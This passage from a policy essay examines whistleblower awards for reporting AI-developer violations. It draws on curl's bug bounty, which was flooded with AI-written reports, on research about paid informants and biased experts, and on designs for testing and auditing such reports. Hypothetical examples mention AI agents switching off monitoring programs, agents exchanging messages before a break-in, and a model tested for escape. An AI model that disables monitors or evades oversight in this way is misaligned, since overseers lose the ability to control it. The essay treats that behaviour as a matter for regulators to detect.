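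A tenfold increase in false reports is only an assumption, and awards do not always bring in many more reports. In Dey and colleagues' study, larger awards increased the number of False Claims Act suits by 6.9 percent, although a lawsuit costs far more to file than a tip. India's securities regulator began offering rewards for tips about insider trading in December 2019 and received five in the first six years, then 25 in the next year, according to *Whistleblower tipoffs on insider trading up sharply* (Mampatta, 2026). Potential informants may have felt unsafe coming forward because the scheme does not require the regulator to order compensation or reinstatement for people who suffer retaliation. A large increase in reports seems most likely where filing costs almost nothing and anyone can find something to allege.

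### Machine-written reports at curl

Those conditions held for curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In 2019 its small team of maintainers started paying for reports of security flaws. By early 2024 they had received 415 reports, of which 64 described real vulnerabilities, 77 described other bugs, and the remaining 66 percent were useless, according to CNews' *Разработчик суперпопулярной утилиты для Linux перестал выплачивать деньги* (2026).

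Then people started using AI to write reports. Only about 5 percent of reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability, compared with 15 percent of those received by early 2024, according to Хакер's *Bug bounty программа Curl закрывается из-за ИИ-слопа* (2026). Three or four of the security team's seven members checked each report, which took 30 minutes to three hours. If each reviewer spent that long, a report took 1.5 to 12 hours of work. The team would then have spent 10 to 80 hours per confirmed vulnerability when 15 percent of reports were real, and 30 to 240 hours when 5 percent were.

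In January 2026 the curl project received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the bug bounty on 31 January. He wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The project said a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports.

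The invented reports have been practically gone since spring, according to Stenberg (2026) in *ignore the slop*. But the reports that replaced them kept the team just as busy. Within a few months curl received hundreds, all written with some help from AI and most of them accurate. According to Stenberg (2026) in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a report can now take hours or even days to assess. Several people often report the same flaw because they run the same tools. In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to rest (*curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва*, 2026).

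From 26 October, curl required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where volunteers could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) writes that more than 90 percent of recent submissions were below high severity. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, but sees no way to avoid this.

Ending the bounty probably drove away some people who were guessing for money, but it is hard to tell how many. AI tools improved over the same months, so those people might have begun sending accurate reports even if curl had kept paying. AI does not fully explain the earlier flood of reports either, because Stenberg's data showed no similar increase in 2025 at several other open-source projects on the same bounty platform. The later flood shows that reports can overwhelm a team that pays nothing for them.

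Curl's maintainers could expose an invented report by checking whether the function it cited existed in their code. An AI authority would have a harder job, because it cannot check a test log against the developer's systems without opening an inquiry. It should therefore ask for details that an outsider would struggle to invent, such as file names, dates and the names of people who were present, and compare them with records that the law already requires developers to submit.

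An authority should also expect many reports that are true but unimportant. Someone could use software to compare every sentence of a developer's published safety framework with its public statements and report each discrepancy as a violation. Curl handles minor reports in public, but doing that here could reveal who the whistleblower is and warn the developer. The authority could instead publish a list of minor breaches that earn no award.

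### Seven ways to filter reports

Each filter in the table stops some false reports and loses some true ones.

| Filter | False reports it stops | True reports it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Statement under penalty of perjury | Deliberate lies by people whom the authority can identify | Reports from people who are unsure what they saw |
| Ban on repeat filers | Floods from a few people | A later true report from someone whom staff misjudged |
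| Refundable deposit | Mass filing of reports that have almost no chance | Reports from people who cannot pay or fear being traced |
| Reputation score | Weak reports from habitual filers | Reports from people who have never filed before |
| Mandatory lawyer | Claims that a lawyer expects to lose | True claims that would earn small awards |
| 60-day credibility review | Those that staff can disprove in time | Complicated reports that staff cannot check in time |
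| Award based on accuracy | Exaggeration in reports that succeed | Useful details that the reporter is unsure about |

The chips bill, like the SEC programme, pays only for information submitted under penalty of perjury. The U.S. Senate's text also withdraws protection against retaliation from anyone who knows her report is false. These rules do little to prevent false reports from a person who asks a chatbot to analyse documents and believes its answer. According to ITPro, Stenberg concluded after a long discussion with someone who had submitted a machine-written report that such people are often ordinary and misled. A better reporting form would ask the engineer to separate what she saw herself from what a colleague or a program told her, and to swear only to what she saw.

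Banning repeat filers could greatly reduce the number of reports with little effort. If the SEC had refused tips from its two mass filers, it would have received about 44 percent fewer in fiscal 2025. But the chips bill would let the Secretary of Commerce ban anyone who had submitted "multiple" reports that staff judged not credible, including people who had filed honestly. Beri and Baker describe whistleblowing as a long process, often with several unsuccessful reports. Harry Markopolos warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff repeatedly over several years before the fraud collapsed, and a ban like this could have stopped him. It would be safer to put a repeat filer's reports at the back of the queue and ban only people who had lied. The bill also lets people report anonymously, which makes any ban easy to evade.

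Several readers of Hackaday's *The CURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) suggested a refundable fee for each report. Another reader objected that a small fee would not deter anyone hoping for a large bounty, and a large fee would keep out people who found a real bug by accident.

The objection is sound for a carefully prepared lie. A false report with a 1 percent chance of earning $8.4 million is worth $84,000 on average, so a $100 deposit would not deter it. But if software wrote thousands of reports, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, each would be worth only $84 and the deposit would make them unprofitable. One reader proposed charging only for an account's first few reports, to stop banned people from opening new accounts. That would be a poor rule for whistleblowers, because most of them probably report only once and would have to pay. The authority could instead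 let everyone file two free reports a year, require a deposit for each further report, and return it if the report was honest, even if it was wrong.

Reputation scores have a similar weakness. A bounty platform can give priority to researchers whose earlier reports proved correct, which makes sense for people who look for flaws for a living. The engineer has no record, so a score would put her behind professional bounty hunters even though she alone has the test log. Curl tried using reputation differently, by threatening to ban and publicly ridicule people who sent worthless reports. According to ITPro, one person who had sent such a report said their professional life had been ruined. An authority that promised whistleblowers confidentiality could not publicly ridicule them, and the threat would also frighten off careful people.

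Under the chips bill, the Secretary would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. She would have to be updated within 90 days of filing.

The informant could then expect further news at least every 90 days. These deadlines would stop officials from setting an awkward report aside indefinitely. But the bill sets out no step between judging a report credible and investigating it formally, so the authority would have to fit any second review into the same 60 days. If it had too few staff for the number of reports, they might reject any they could not check quickly.

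Sixty days is also too long for some AI dangers. If the employee who saw agents exchanging messages had reported it on 20 June, the deadline would have been 19 August, more than a month after the July break-in. An authority could promise to read urgent reports within a day, but it could not rely on informants to say which were urgent. Stenberg writes that researchers almost never understate the severity of a flaw. The form should instead ask for facts that indicate urgency, such as whether the model is running now and whether it can reach outside systems.

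Under the bill, the Secretary must also consider accuracy when setting an award. Accuracy could triple the engineer's award, which gives her a good reason not to exaggerate. The rule does not deter someone whose whole report is false, because that person receives nothing if the report fails and would seem accurate if it succeeded. It could also lead the engineer to leave out a suspicion that would have helped investigators. To avoid this, the Secretary could judge accuracy only on what the engineer claimed to have seen.

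### Lawyers as a filter

California's AB 2021, as introduced in February 2026, would use lawyers to screen reports. According to National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026), the bill would pay people who report privacy violations 15 to 33 percent of the resulting fine or settlement, but only if they have a lawyer. People without a lawyer could still report violations.

A lawyer who is paid only when a client wins has good reason to turn away weak claims. Suppose she charges a third of the award and expects to do $200,000 of work. For an award of $8.4 million, she would take a case with more than about a 7 percent chance of success and refuse a false claim with a 1 percent chance. But 30 percent of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $300,000, and her third would be $100,000, so she would refuse that case even if she were certain to win.

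Requiring a lawyer therefore filters out small claims as well as false ones. AB 2021 partly addresses this by letting the privacy agency add the whistleblower's reasonable legal fees to the company's penalty. An AI law that required lawyers would need the same provision, at least while its fines were as low as California's.

Lawyers may also influence which tips officials take seriously. Platt has criticised the SEC's programme for giving specialist lawyers and former officials privileged attention. If he is right, the chance that an engineer's report is investigated depends partly on whom she can hire.

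Some firms advertise such an advantage. When Silver Law Group (2026) announced a client's $19.95 million award, it claimed that experienced counsel "may significantly increase the likelihood" of an SEC investigation. It had worked on the case with the firm of David Chase, a former SEC prosecutor. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, is now a partner at a firm that represents whistleblowers, according to Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). Jane Norberg, another former head of the office, contributed to the advisory that Mondaq published. None of this proves favouritism, and a firm looking for clients benefits from claiming that lawyers make a difference.

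There are good replies to Platt. Lawyers choose strong cases and present them clearly, so their clients would do better even if officials ignored who represented them. Lawyers also reject weak claims at no cost to the public, and informants who want to stay anonymous need them. A lawyer who is a former official knows what evidence investigators look for, which helps clients without any special favour.

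An authority could test which explanation is right. It could take 200 tips filed by lawyers, remove the lawyers' names from a random half, and ask staff to grade them all. If staff passed 50 of the 100 tips with names and 30 of the 100 without, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The authority could then hide lawyers' names during triage, which would cost very little. A waiting period before former officials could represent informants would also help, although it would not affect well-connected lawyers who had never worked at the authority.

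Beri and Baker recommend an official advice service to help potential whistleblowers work out whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. It could also help the engineer organise her evidence, even if the likely award was too small to interest a lawyer. The advisers should not also triage reports, because they might be reluctant to reject one they had encouraged.

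### Staff who can read a test log

Someone with no technical training might see the agents' messages about a scoring program as harmless chatter. A report that a model had "tried to escape" might alarm the same person, even though researchers had told it to in a test. Triage staff without AI expertise can therefore reject true reports and pass false ones.

Debevoise advises companies to include AI experts in the teams that investigate whistleblowers' allegations, or to give those teams access to consultants. An authority needs AI experts earlier, when it decides which allegations to investigate. Suppose experts spent four hours on each of the 9,840 reports in the example rather than two, and passed 1 percent of the false ones instead of 5 percent. The extra reading would occupy 12 employees for a year, but the authority would avoid 392 mistaken investigations, which would have occupied 98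 employees for a year. Even if the experts cost three times as much as other staff, the authority would save money.

The SEC (2026) reports that its enforcement division has started to hire such people, including technologists and data specialists in fiscal 2026, and has opened an office for advanced data analysis. A new group that combats fraud against ordinary investors uses AI tools and has reviewed numerous tips and complaints. Its work has led to more than a dozen investigations, though the SEC does not say how many true tips the group missed.

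AI could also help an authority sort reports about AI, for example by grouping duplicates or checking whether a log is consistent. Letting it reject reports would be riskier, because people could use similar software to rewrite a false report until it passed. A developer would also have a conflict of interest if its model did the sorting. The authority should therefore run the software itself and have a person read any report that alleges serious danger.

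The authority would struggle to find out how many true reports it had rejected. In the example with awards, triage rejects four true reports and 9,310 false ones. A random sample of 60 rejected reports would have less than a 3 percent chance of including any of the four. The authority should instead ask a second expert to review every rejected report that alleges a danger to life, and take random samples from the rest.

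## Weighing evidence from paid witnesses and paid experts

A report that passes triage can still be false. In the earlier example with awards, only 7 percent of the reports that reached investigators were true. The engineer who reported the missing safety test may also become a witness, and she receives up to $6 million if the authority wins and nothing if it loses. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give her testimony. Most of the research on that question comes from criminal justice, where prosecutors have long rewarded informants.

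### What a reward does to a witness's statement

In an experiment by Swanner, Beike and Cole (2010), 129 people did a computer exercise with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The computer appeared to crash and lose data. The partner then either admitted causing the crash or denied it, and the researchers asked the participant to sign a statement that the partner had admitted it. Some participants had an incentive to sign. According to the University of Arkansas' *Research Shows an Incentive to Snitch Produces False Information*, the incentive made no difference when the partner had admitted causing the crash, but it led more people to sign the false statement when the partner had denied it.

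The incentive also led people to leave out mitigating details. Some signers who were offered no incentive added that the crash was an honest mistake, caused for example by the speed of the test, but no one who was offered an incentive did so. An engineer hoping for an award might similarly report that a monitor was off without mentioning that a power failure had shut it down.

The main finding applies less well to AI whistleblowers. Truthful participants lost almost nothing by signing, so few of them needed an incentive to do it. An engineer can lose her job and her equity, so an award may bring in true reports that she would otherwise withhold. The experiment is most relevant to claims that nobody else can check, such as an engineer's account of a private conversation in which her manager told her to skip the test.

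Robertson and Winkelman argue in *Incentives, lies, and disclosure* that inducements weaken testimony as evidence even when prosecutors act in good faith. They asked people to imagine being in prison and receiving up to four increasingly generous offers to testify that another prisoner had confessed. When the prisoner had confessed, 94 percent were willing to testify. When he had not, 7 percent agreed to lie for the smallest offer, and the total had reached 20 percent by the largest offer, which was immunity and financial support. These figures come from Mecikalski, Street and colleagues (2025), in *Law, Research, and Recommendations Regarding Jailhouse Informant Witnesses*.

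Testimony, like triage, multiplies the odds that a claim is true. The multiplier is 94/20, or 4.7, at the largest offer and up to 94/7, or about 13, at the smallest. Someone who initially thought the claim was 50 percent likely to be true would end up 82 percent confident in the first case and up to 93 percent confident in the second.

In the first experiment in *A Snitching Enterprise* (2022), 27 percent of 99 people were willing to give false testimony after up to four offers. Whether the reward was certain or only possible made no significant difference. An experiment with 99 people could easily have missed a real difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that uncertain awards are harmless. In a second experiment, 17 percent of 289 people agreed after a single offer, and a large offer persuaded more of them than a small one. Participants in both experiments were imagining a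 prison sentence, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many AI engineers would lie for money.

Accurate details are also weaker proof of honesty than they seem. Neuschatz and colleagues (2021) studied transcripts from 22 rape trials in which DNA evidence later helped clear the defendant. Prosecution informants typically gave four or five details about the crime, and about two-thirds of these were correct, although the confessions they reported were false. Some informants get details from the police or by deception. In 1989 a prisoner, Leslie White, showed on television how he could get them by phone while posing as a police officer.

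File names and dates help an authority decide whether to investigate a report about an AI developer. But a dismissed employee could learn them from a former colleague, and investigators can reveal them in their questions. The authority should therefore write down everything the reporter knows before telling her anything, and record every later conversation.

Investigators can't rely on their impression of her either. In a 2005 study, Kassin asked 10 prisoners to each give one true and one false confession. Students and police officers told them apart 53.9 percent of the time, only slightly better than guessing, and the police did worse than the students.

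### Whether the listener discounts the reward

Disclosing a reward should help if the person deciding the case gives the testimony less weight. Neuschatz and colleagues (2008) tested this in two experiments in which mock jurors read a trial transcript. In some versions, an accomplice, a jailhouse informant or a member of the community testified that the defendant had confessed. Half of these witnesses had received an incentive. The mock jurors convicted more often when a witness reported a confession. They recognised that rewarded witnesses were more self-interested, but the incentive changed neither their verdicts nor how truthful they thought the witness was.

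That finding is tentative, because the two experiments had only a 10 percent and a 21 percent chance of detecting effects as small as the ones they observed. Most later studies also found no effect on verdicts, but Maeder and Pica (2014) found that incentives of any size led to fewer guilty verdicts.

People seem to explain a witness's behaviour by her character rather than her situation. In a follow-up study, 73 percent of participants thought the witness had testified for a reason such as wanting to do the right thing, whether or not she had received an incentive. Mecikalski and colleagues add that jurors may trust a prosecutor to have checked a witness before calling her. Someone ruling on an AI case could similarly assume that a report is sound because it passed triage. A specialist judge or official may be more sceptical than a mock juror, but these experiments do not test that.

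A witness can also affect how people interpret other evidence. In a 2021 study by Jenkins and colleagues, participants compared the handwriting on a robber's note with the suspect's. They were more likely to judge that the samples matched after reading testimony from an informant whose details fitted the crime. In another experiment, people picked a robber from a line-up and then learned that an informant had implicated someone else. When they saw the same line-up again, 80 percent changed their choice.

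This is probably the most important result for an AI investigation. A technician who has read the engineer's account may see deception in an ambiguous transcript that she would otherwise have thought harmless. The authority would then count the report and the technician's opinion as two pieces of evidence, even though the report had influenced the opinion.

### How American courts came to accept paid informants

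In *Williamson v. United States* (1962), government agents had promised an informant named Moye $200 if he could "catch" one suspected bootlegger and $100 for another, plus $10 a day in expenses. The appeals court reversed the conviction. It would not accept a fee for evidence that named people had committed future crimes without some justification, because such a fee could lead an informant to frame an innocent person or talk him into a crime.

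The same court, the Fifth Circuit, abandoned the rule 25 years later in *United States v. Cervantes-Pacheco* (1987). Frank Kelly, a pilot who had worked as an informant in more than 35 cases, had infiltrated a group smuggling marijuana from Colombia. The smugglers gave him a $20,000 advance, which he handed to investigators. After he testified, a drug enforcement agent said he would recommend paying Kelly $20,000 for a "great" performance. Kelly said the fee did not depend on a conviction, but two dissenting judges thought it did.

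The majority reasoned that courts already let accomplices testify in return for shorter sentences, which is a stronger temptation to lie than a fee. It held that an informant with a contingent fee may testify and that the jury should judge his credibility. It relied on four safeguards:

- The government must not knowingly use or encourage perjury.
- It must tell the accused about the fee in full and in time.
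- The accused must be able to question the informant and the government's agents about the fee.
- The judge should carefully warn the jury about the credibility of a paid witness.

Another appeals court followed the decision in *United States v. Terrill*, where the defendant complained that drug agents had singled him out and paid an informant a contingent fee to gather evidence against him.

Judge Goldberg answered in dissent that the temptation created by plea bargains shows that they are a problem too, not that fees are safe. His argument is the stronger one. The majority makes a strong case for letting informants testify when other evidence supports them, and one of the smugglers had admitted nearly everything Kelly said. But the majority's confidence in juries looks less justified given later experiments. The engineer's award would also be 300 times Kelly's fee and depend entirely on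 the outcome.

The exceptions that the Fifth Circuit developed before 1987 are still useful to someone designing an AI scheme. The court allowed paid informants to testify when the government had promised no specific sum for convicting a particular person, when the government already knew that the suspect was breaking the law, or when other evidence fully supported the informant. An AI authority could follow the same principles by offering awards for reports of violations by any developer and never basing a ruling on a paid witness alone.

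An agency that divides work among its staff can fail to disclose promises made to witnesses. In *Giglio v. United States* (1972), one prosecutor promised a bank teller leniency in return for his testimony, but the prosecutor who tried the case did not know about the promise. The Supreme Court still reversed the conviction because the jury had not heard about it. An AI authority could make the same mistake if it keeps award decisions away from the people who decide liability. Its award team should therefore send a record of every promise to the lawyers who disclose evidence to the accused, but leave out how much the team expects to pay.

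Private funders face a different legal risk. A federal statute forbids giving anything of value for testimony under oath. In 1998, a panel of judges in *United States v. Singleton* held that a prosecutor's offer of leniency violated it. The full court disagreed the following year because it interpreted "whoever" in the statute as excluding the government. A foundation that supplemented awards might not have that exemption. Its trustees would be safer paying for information and documents that reach the authority than paying for testimony. *Asymmetries and Incentives in Plea Bargaining and Evidence Production* (2012) similarly distinguishes regulated payments for physical evidence from payments for testimony.

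### Experts who work for one side

American lawyers' ethics rules forbid paying any witness a fee that depends on winning. The reasons for this ban are stronger for experts than for informants. Only a few people may have seen the engineer's test log, so an authority that refused to hear anyone with a stake in the case could lose the facts. But the authority can usually choose among several experts who have no such stake. It is also harder to prove that an expert lied, because experts give opinions.

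The ban on contingent fees for experts binds lawyers more firmly than it binds courts. In a separate opinion in Kelly's case, Judge Rubin wrote that courts had let experts with contingent fees testify and that he could find none that still excluded them. An AI law should therefore include the ban in its rules of evidence. Otherwise, an outsider who analysed a developer's model for an award could testify as an expert on that analysis while standing to receive up to 30 percent of the fine. She should be free to explain what she did, but another expert should repeat the work.

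Banning contingent fees doesn't make experts neutral. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on assessing sexual offenders in return for some paid consulting, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) describes how they paid 108 experts to score the same offenders' files on two standard measures of risk. The researchers misled some experts into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others into thinking they were working for the defence.

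Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. At that largest difference, if the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen expert on the prosecution side would give a higher score than one on the defense side about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The experts probably did not notice this tendency. Murrie says in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that people talk about hired guns but "nobody thinks they're the hired gun".

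This experiment carries over to AI better than the ones on informants because its participants were professionals doing their usual work from written files. An expert who reads transcripts and grades how dangerous a model's answers are does very similar work. The bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two measures, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The bias should therefore affect an expert who counts how often an agent switched off a monitor less than one who decides whether the agent "intended" to deceive anyone.

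Even a structured test leaves some choices to the expert. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a 2014 survey of 109 experts about how they report and interpret scores from such a test, including which group of offenders they use for comparison. AI experts also choose what to compare a result with. A failure rate of 1.5 percent sounds alarming next to a competitor's 0.1 percent but reassuring next to the previous model's 5 percent, so the authority should choose the comparison before anyone sees the result.

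### Turning a tip into evidence

The safest way to use a paid report is to build a case that doesn't rely on it. For a report that a model behaves dangerously, an authority could take the following steps.

1. Investigators treat the report as a lead. They write down what it alleges, which rule the behaviour would break and what finding would disprove the allegation.
2. They secure the logs, the exact version of the model, its settings and the records of who changed them, if possible before the developer learns of the report. A developer can otherwise update the model and honestly say that it no longer behaves that way. If investigators request the same records from several teams, the request gives away less about who reported.
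3. A specialist who will not run the test writes the plan. It fixes the conditions, the number of runs, how to grade a transcript, the comparison and the pass mark, and an outside body keeps a dated copy.
4. Technicians run the test without knowing that anyone filed a report or could earn a reward. The request should look like a routine check and should not say whether the authority or the developer wanted it.
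5. They record every run, including those in which nothing happened and those that crashed. If the plan allows a second attempt, it also explains how to combine the results.
6. The authority tells the developer that the person who supplied the lead may receive an award, and on what terms. It also hands over the failed reproductions and anything in her statements that would help the developer.

Blind testing has limits because technicians may guess why they have received an unusual request, particularly after press coverage. A blind test also can't reproduce a past event, such as a manager's decision to skip a test. For evidence of such an event, investigators need the developer's records and witnesses with no claim to an award.

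The developer doesn't always need to know the reporter's name. If the authority proves its case from secured logs and its own tests, the reporter doesn't have to testify, and the developer can challenge that evidence without questioning her. If the authority relies on her account of a conversation, the developer should be able to question her, which will usually reveal who she is. Investigators should tell her this before she decides whether to testify. A reporter who isn't named may still be easy to identify, for example if only three people could open the log.

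### Three transcripts out of 200 runs

Suppose the law requires a developer to show that its agent switches off a monitoring program in no more than 1 percent of runs of a standard test. An employee runs the test 200 times. The agent switches off the monitor in three of them, and she sends the authority only those three transcripts.

The transcripts may be genuine, but they make the agent look as if it always misbehaves. It misbehaved in 3 of 200 runs, or 1.5 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.3 percent. Even if the true rate were exactly 1 percent, which the law allows, 200 runs would produce three or more failures about a third of the time. Her full results would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

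The authority's reporting form should ask how many runs she made and how she chose what to send. Awards may discourage people from volunteering facts that weaken their reports, as the incentive did in the computer-crash experiment, and a direct question makes such facts harder to leave out. Investigators can check her answer against the developer's logs. If she wrote that she had made three runs and the logs show more, she made a false statement, but if nobody asked, she may simply have sent what seemed important.

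It can take many runs to see such rare behaviour even once, and far more to test whether its rate exceeds 1 percent. If the authority did 1,000 runs and counted 16 or more failures as a violation, it would miss an agent with a 1.5 percent failure rate more than half the time.

With 5,000 runs, the plan could set the threshold for failing the test at 63 failures. An agent at the legal limit of 1 percent would fail 50 runs on average and reach the threshold about 4 percent of the time. An agent with a 1.5 percent failure rate would fail 75 runs on average and reach it about 93 percent of the time. The authority must not repeat the test until it gets the result it wants, because over five tests a lawful agent at the limit would have nearly a one in five chance of failing at least once.

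Grading errors can produce the same numbers. If the grading software wrongly flags 1.5 percent of harmless transcripts, it will flag about three in 200 even when the agent has done nothing wrong. To catch this, the technicians should also run the test on a system known to leave its monitor on and mix the two sets of transcripts. People who don't know which system produced each transcript should then read every one the software flagged.

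If the technicians count 40 genuine failures in 5,000 runs, or 0.8 percent, the employee was right that the agent can switch off its monitor, but the developer did not break the 1 percent rule. She would receive no award, though she should keep her protection against retaliation. If they count none, the true rate under their conditions is almost certainly below 0.1 percent, and three failures in 200 runs would be very unlikely at that rate. Investigators would need to find out whether she used a different version or different settings, or invented the transcripts.

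The 197 uneventful runs would matter much less if the law required the developer to report every case in which an agent switched off its monitor. One genuine case would then be enough. The authority would need to confirm from the secured logs that it happened, and a failure to reproduce it would not clear the developer.

### Checks on a running scheme

Bias is rarely visible in a single case, because investigators can usually give a plausible reason for each decision. An authority therefore needs to look for patterns across many cases. An inspector general, who reviews a government agency independently of its managers, could do this.

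The inspector could plant test reports among the real ones. She could write 100 pairs of false reports, each pair describing the same evidence and the same danger but naming an invented developer with high revenue in one version and low revenue in the other. If staff passed 20 of the 100 reports about high-revenue developers and 8 of the 100 about low-revenue ones, the prospect of a large fine would probably be influencing them. Planted true reports, adapted from old cases, would show how many real violations staff miss. The inspector would have to withdraw each test report before it took up much of an investigator's time. In an authority that received almost 10,000 reports a year, the 200 false reports would add only about 2 percent.

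She could test the experts similarly, by sending them the same transcripts but telling half that the authority had requested the grading and half that the developer had. Higher danger scores from those who believed they were working for the authority would show the same bias Murrie and colleagues found.

Regrading finished cases is slower but uses real evidence. In *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012), two independent raters rescored the files of 44 offenders to whom opposing experts had given different scores. An inspector could give regraders the evidence from a sample of AI cases without the original decision or any mention of an award. If the regraders rejected 6 of 60 findings of violation and found violations in 6 of 60 dismissed cases, the errors would run equally in both directions, which would suggest an unclear rule or difficult evidence.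 If they rejected 15 of the findings and changed only 2 of the dismissals, the original investigators were leaning towards violations. Award money would be a likely cause if most of those 15 cases came from people who stood to earn an award.

The regraders see only what the original investigators collected. If an investigator stopped looking as soon as she had enough to convict, the file may lack evidence that would have cleared the company. The inspector should therefore redo a few investigations from the start, much as engineers in Gujarat took new pollution readings instead of checking the auditors' arithmetic.

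Reversal rates on appeal are easy to collect but harder to interpret. If courts overturn findings more often when the reporters were eligible for an award, the authority may be too ready to believe them. But developers choose which findings to appeal, and they will fight hardest over the largest fines, which also produce the largest awards, so the inspector should compare cases with similar fines. An authority with few cases will also have to wait years for a clear answer. If courts overturned three of ten findings from eligible reporters and one of ten from others, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 29 percent of the time. A very low reversal rate doesn't prove that the findings were accurate, since courts may defer to the authority on technical questions.

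The last check compares how often investigators substantiate reports from people who are eligible for an award and from people who are not. The comparison has to group reporters by whether they were eligible when they filed. Awards follow only successful cases, so every report that earned one is substantiated by definition. The ineligible group could include people who gave up any award at the start and people whose jobs disqualify them under the rules.

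A lower substantiation rate among reporters eligible for awards would suggest that awards attract weaker reports. Reviewing those reports takes staff time, but the lower rate does not show that anyone has been too ready to find violations. A higher rate could mean that awards bring in better evidence, or that investigators try harder when a large fine is possible. Blind regrading can help distinguish these explanations. If investigators substantiated 30 percent of reports from eligible people and 20 percent of the others, and regraders agreed with nearly all the findings in both groups, the eligible reporters probably had better evidence. If regraders rejected a much larger share of the findings from eligible reporters, the higher rate would suggest bias.
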